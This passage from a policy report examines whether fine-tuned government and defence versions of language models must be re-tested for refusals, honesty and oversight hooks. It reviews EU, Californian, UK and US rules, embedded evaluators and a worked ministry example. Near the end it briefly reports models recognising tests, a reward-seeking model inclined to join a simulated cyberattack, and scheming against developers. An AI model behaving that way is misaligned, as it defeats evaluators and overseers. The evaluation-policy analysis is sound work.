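The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

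None of this would bind the ministry while it used its system only for defence, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. If the ministry let customs officers use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would cover that use. The General version also remains subject to the EU's rules when its developer sells it there.

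### California and the United Kingdom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any fine-tuning, so a small fine-tune of a large enough model is still a frontier model under the law. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

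The law does not define "substantially modified", so a developer could argue that training on a few thousand examples doesn't qualify. The required assessments cover catastrophic risks, so they would include whether a model refuses to help with biological weapons but not most everyday dishonesty. Developers are allowed to remove details from published reports to protect national security, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities. The public might therefore learn little from a report on a government version.

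The UK Ministry of Defence published rules for its own AI in November 2024, in Joint Service Publication 936. The rules put into practice five ethical principles from 2022. The reliability principle requires teams to keep reviewing and testing how a system performs, particularly as it learns or moves to a new context. This applies to military systems regardless of computing power, so a fine-tune for intelligence work should prompt some new testing. However, the principle does not mention refusals or honesty, so a team that tested only how accurately its model summarised reports could reasonably believe it had complied.

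The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | What triggers action | Who must act | Behaviour covered | Defence or national security use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Effect on security or privacy | Cloud provider | None specified | Unclassified cloud services only |
| Pentagon authorisation | Cyber risk | Department of War | None specified | Covered |
| June 2026 memorandum | Adoption; material changes by suppliers | Agencies | Oversight and reliability | Covered |
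| Directive 3000.09 | Changes to a weapon after operational tests | Department of War | Critical safety features | Weapons only |
| M-25-21 | High-impact use | Civilian agencies | Performance and human oversight | National security systems excluded |
| M-26-04 | Purchase of a language model | Agencies and suppliers | Truthfulness and neutrality | Exceptions allowed |
| June 2026 executive order | A developer volunteers a model | Government testers | Cyber abilities | Not specified |
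| EU, general-purpose models | Modification above a third of original compute | Whoever modifies the model | Serious risks, for the most capable models | Exclusion for defence-only systems |
| EU, high-risk systems | Substantial modification | System's provider | Oversight, accuracy and robustness | Excluded if the only use |
| California | New or substantially modified frontier model | Developer | Catastrophic risks | Lawful federal activity excluded from the risk definition |
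| UK defence rules | Learning or a new context | Defence teams | Reliability | Covered |

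## How could accreditation require re-evaluation, and what are the objections?

No current rule requires a defence ministry to compare its tuned model with the General version. A rule requiring this would have to specify which changes call for new tests, how thorough those tests must be, what the supplier has to show and what happens if the model fails. Nobody appears to have published a complete scheme like this for Government versions. The closest proposals cover AI companies' internal use of their own models, and the closest scheme already in operation covers medical devices.

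### What should trigger new tests?

The simplest rule would require re-evaluation after any change to the weights. This is easy to enforce with a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if even one weight does. If the hash no longer matches the one in the approval, the approval lapses. But this rule treats all changes alike. Compressing a model alters many weights, yet it rarely harmed the monitors that Duan tested. The hash also stays the same when someone loosens a filter or rewrites the system prompt, so an approver would need to record those settings too.

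A measured change in behaviour is a more relevant trigger for re-evaluation, but detecting one also requires testing. In practice, this means running a short test after every change to the model and a full evaluation only if the short test finds a problem.

A change of use can call for re-evaluation even if the model stays the same. Answers about missile parts that suit cleared analysts may be inappropriate for customs officers. Only the agency knows who its users are, so it would have to report such a change itself.

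Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers and outside evaluators agree in advance on what should trigger a re-evaluation. Their examples include a major increase in a model's abilities, access to new tools, changes to monitoring, a serious incident and evidence that a safety control has failed. They wrote the list for companies' internal use of AI, but it would suit government versions well, since several of these events don't change the model's weights.

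They also point out that evaluators often can't see such events and depend on the developer to report them. With a government version, evaluators would often depend on the client for these reports. Unannounced visits, which nuclear and food inspectors already make, would reduce that dependence. An inspector could arrive at the ministry and compare the hash of the running model with that of the approved version.

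### How thorough should the tests be?

Charnock and colleagues favour matching each review to the event that prompted it. A short test is practical to run after every change, but it detects only large failures.

Suppose the short test has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten subjects, and the approver orders a full evaluation if the model answers two or more in any subject. A model that now answers 32% of phishing requests would fail on phishing 88% of the time. If the rate had risen only from 2% to 5%, it would fail on that subject just 9% of the time. An unchanged model that answers 2% of requests in every subject would have a 15% chance of triggering an unnecessary full evaluation.

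Accreditation would therefore need to back up short tests with a full evaluation against the original General version at fixed intervals. The table shows one way to arrange the tiers.

| Change | Test | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| New filter setting or system prompt | Short test | Restore the old setting |
| Fine-tuning of a kind agreed in advance | Short test, with a full evaluation every year | Return to the earlier version |
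| New General version, or any other fine-tuning | Full evaluation | Keep the earlier version |
| New users or tasks | Full evaluation with questions suited to them | Restrict the model to its original users |
| Serious incident | Investigation of that incident | Restrict use until the fault is corrected |

### What the supplier must show

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which outsiders then try to verify or disprove. Apollo tests models for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, but the same approach would suit customisation.

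The supplier would claim that the ministry's model answers more questions about smuggling reports for cleared analysts, that its harmful compliance has risen by no more than two percentage points in any other subject, and that its honesty and oversight hooks are no worse than before. A claim that the model "remains safe" would be useless because no test result could clearly disprove it.

If the supplier can't support its claims, returning to the earlier version is usually the safest remedy. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* pairs its approval rule with a fallback to the existing model. On an air-gapped network, this works only if the client has kept a copy that still runs. If the old version has faults that the update was meant to correct, it may be better to keep the new version but limit it to certain users or have a person check its answers.

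### The FDA's advance change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get future changes authorised in advance. The changes are covered by the original marketing application, so the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for each one, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The FDA first finalised its guidance in December 2024, broadening the title from machine learning in the draft to AI in general (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*).

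The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the method for developing, checking and introducing them;
- an assessment of their effects.

Suppose a program looks for tumours in lung scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. The manufacturer could release a retrained version that finds 96%, but if it finds only 93%, the old version stays in use. If the manufacturer wants the program to look for heart disease as well, it has to apply again, because a plan should keep the device within its intended use.

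Such a plan would suit the ministry in some ways, because the ministry expects to tune its model every few months, on the same kind of reports and by the same method. The approver could set the method, the tests and the largest acceptable losses once, and the ministry could install each version that passed without waiting for a new decision. The approver would need to see the plan and the results, but not necessarily every classified report.

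The comparison with a tumour detector has limits, however. The detector has one task and a correct answer for each scan, while a language model could fail in ways the plan doesn't list. A sound method also doesn't guarantee a sound model, as Paramkusham's three very different copies showed. A plan for a language model should therefore require tests of every new copy, including some questions that neither the developer nor the ministry has seen. The FDA is also independent of the manufacturers it regulates, whereas a defence ministry might approve its own model.

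### Who could do the testing?

The developer knows the model best and already has the tests for the General version. But it wants the sale, and its staff may lack permission to read the client's documents. The agency using the model can write realistic questions and judge the answers, but it asked for fewer refusals and may be in a hurry. It may also have few people who know how language models fail.

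A government institute has less at stake in any one purchase. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, so it could test a military model without answering to the officers waiting to use it. But its existing agreements with developers are voluntary, so it can lose access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. That institute might be a natural tester for a British ministry's model, but a US agency would probably hesitate to show it American secrets.

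Outside evaluators could be independent of both the developer and the agency. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine. For classified work, they would also need security clearances, which the government grants and can withdraw. An evaluator who feared losing a clearance might be reluctant to criticise the agency.

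Splitting the work may be most practical. The developer could run the full set of unclassified tests, the agency could supply classified questions, and a cleared tester independent of both could choose some questions of its own, check the scoring and recommend a decision.

### What evaluators could see in autumn 2026

OpenAI says it has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements.

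| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions | Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

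Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment for the work. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, will receive the full, unredacted report.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The limits may make the results less conclusive. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo might be unable to conclude firmly whether the models would act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behaviour.

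An outside evaluator may see evidence that it cannot publish, as METR did at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose the redactions, describe in general terms what was missing, and disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

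None of the published terms appears to cover government versions. METR's access to Anthropic wouldn't be enough to monitor Claude Gov in use, because Anthropic's own employees can't see the Department of War's prompts. That access might let METR test the model before delivery, if Anthropic and the Department agreed. The agreements do show that companies will let outsiders examine unreleased models and private test results. For a government version, the evaluators would also need the client's consent and the right clearances.

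### Delay and cost

Testing takes time that a military may feel it doesn't have. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of public release, and developers release new ones every few months. METR's first assessment inside Anthropic took one evaluator three weeks and covered only part of the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents. A later investigation by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI was planned for two days and took six. If a full evaluation took three weeks and a new model arrived every three months, testing would take almost a quarter of each model's time as the newest version.

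The ministry could keep using its approved version during those three weeks, so it would only have to wait for the improvement, which may be small. With short tests and advance plans, most updates also wouldn't need a full evaluation. In an emergency, the approver could let a few users have the new version early, with closer supervision.

Another way to save time is to review a developer's practices periodically instead of reviewing every release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this for the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A similar review could check that a developer tests its Government versions properly. Each new copy would still need at least a short test.

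Cost is a more serious worry for small suppliers. A large developer can spread the expense of cleared testers over many contracts, while a small contractor might have only one. Strict rules could leave governments with only two or three suppliers and make them more dependent on each. Governments could reduce the burden by paying for shared test sets and secure computers. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts, so that each supplier doesn't have to draft its own.

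Exempting small suppliers altogether would be a mistake, because they are likely to build on open-weight models, which may leave the client with no filters or monitoring to fall back on.

### Secrecy

An enemy could learn from a detailed public report which subjects a military model can provide information on and which requests get past its safeguards. This is a good reason to restrict publication, but not to skip the tests, since people with security clearance can run them on a classified network. The approver could still publish that an evaluation took place, who carried it out and whether the model passed. Charnock and colleagues list such a bare statement as one of several levels of disclosure, between publishing nothing and publishing a summary.

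The public would then have to trust the evaluators, and even lawmakers may learn little. In November 2026, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full text, saying it could help other AI developers move faster, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The secrets in that case were commercial, but lawmakers with access to classified material could be given more about a Government version, so a scheme should guarantee them the full results from the start.

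### Would suppliers gain a veto?

The Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic suggests a third objection. If a model must keep its original refusals to be accredited, the company that trained it in effect decides how the military may use it, even where the law permits more.

The scheme can avoid this if the approver, not the supplier, decides which refusals the model must keep. The supplier's original list would be only a starting point, and the approver would also count unnecessary refusals as failures. Comparing each new version with the last is also one way to look for the hidden influence by Anthropic that the government's lawyers feared.

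Giving the government control of the list creates the opposite problem, because an agency could remove every refusal from it. The model would then pass no matter how much harm it helped with. A legislature could prevent this by requiring a minimum set of refusals, such as refusing to help plan attacks on civilians. A supplier could still decline to build a version it objected to.

### Passing without being safe

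A model can pass every test and still behave badly later, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20% later. They also describe Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model that had learned to seek rewards. Automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, but it was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on another company's systems.

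Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to see how a model developed, because testing only the finished model is not enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to certify much. Cotra notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the usual tests.

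This is a strong objection to treating approval as proof of safety. Re-evaluation after customisation is meant to show only that the Government version is no worse than the General version on the properties tested. That is easier to check, but it would miss any hidden fault in the General version, because both versions would have it. Approval should therefore expire after a set period, and serious incidents should reopen it. Evaluators inside the developer could also look for faults in the General version before anyone customises it.

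### One Government version from request to approval

The ministry's smuggling model shows how the pieces could fit together. All the details are invented.

In January, the ministry asks for a model that answers cleared analysts' questions about smuggling reports. It first tries a system prompt that states the analysts' role, but the General version still declines too many legitimate questions. The approver, who works outside the intelligence branch, therefore allows fine-tuning and sets the limits before training starts. Harmful compliance may rise by at most two points, honesty must not get noticeably worse, and every oversight hook must work. The ministry and the developer also agree on a plan to train the model on similar reports every three months.

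The first version fails in February because it complies with far more harmful requests than the General version and overstates its confidence. The analysts keep using the General version while the developer's cleared staff start again, adding examples of requests the model should decline and of answers that express uncertainty.

In March, both versions receive 500 new harmful requests. The General version answers 25 and the new Government version answers 27, with eight new answers and six new refusals. The increase is 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.75, so the cautious estimate is

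0.4 + 1.645 × 0.75 ≈ 1.6 points,

which is within the limit. The new version declines only 4% of legitimate questions, and 88% of the answers it calls 90% certain are right, about the same as for the General version. A cleared outside tester reads a sample of the answers and finds no serious scoring errors. The approver accepts the model for one unit, for a year, and records its hash.

The first planned update arrives in June. In the short test, it answers three of ten phishing requests, so the ministry keeps the March version in service. The developer's cleared staff find that the new reports included intercepted scam emails, which analysts had rewritten for clarity. They remove these emails and retrain the model from the March version, and the result passes.

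In September, the customs service asks to use the same model. The model's weights haven't changed since the June update, but customs officers need different answers and don't have the analysts' clearances. The approver orders a full evaluation with a new list of permitted questions, and the officers use the General version until the evaluation is finished.
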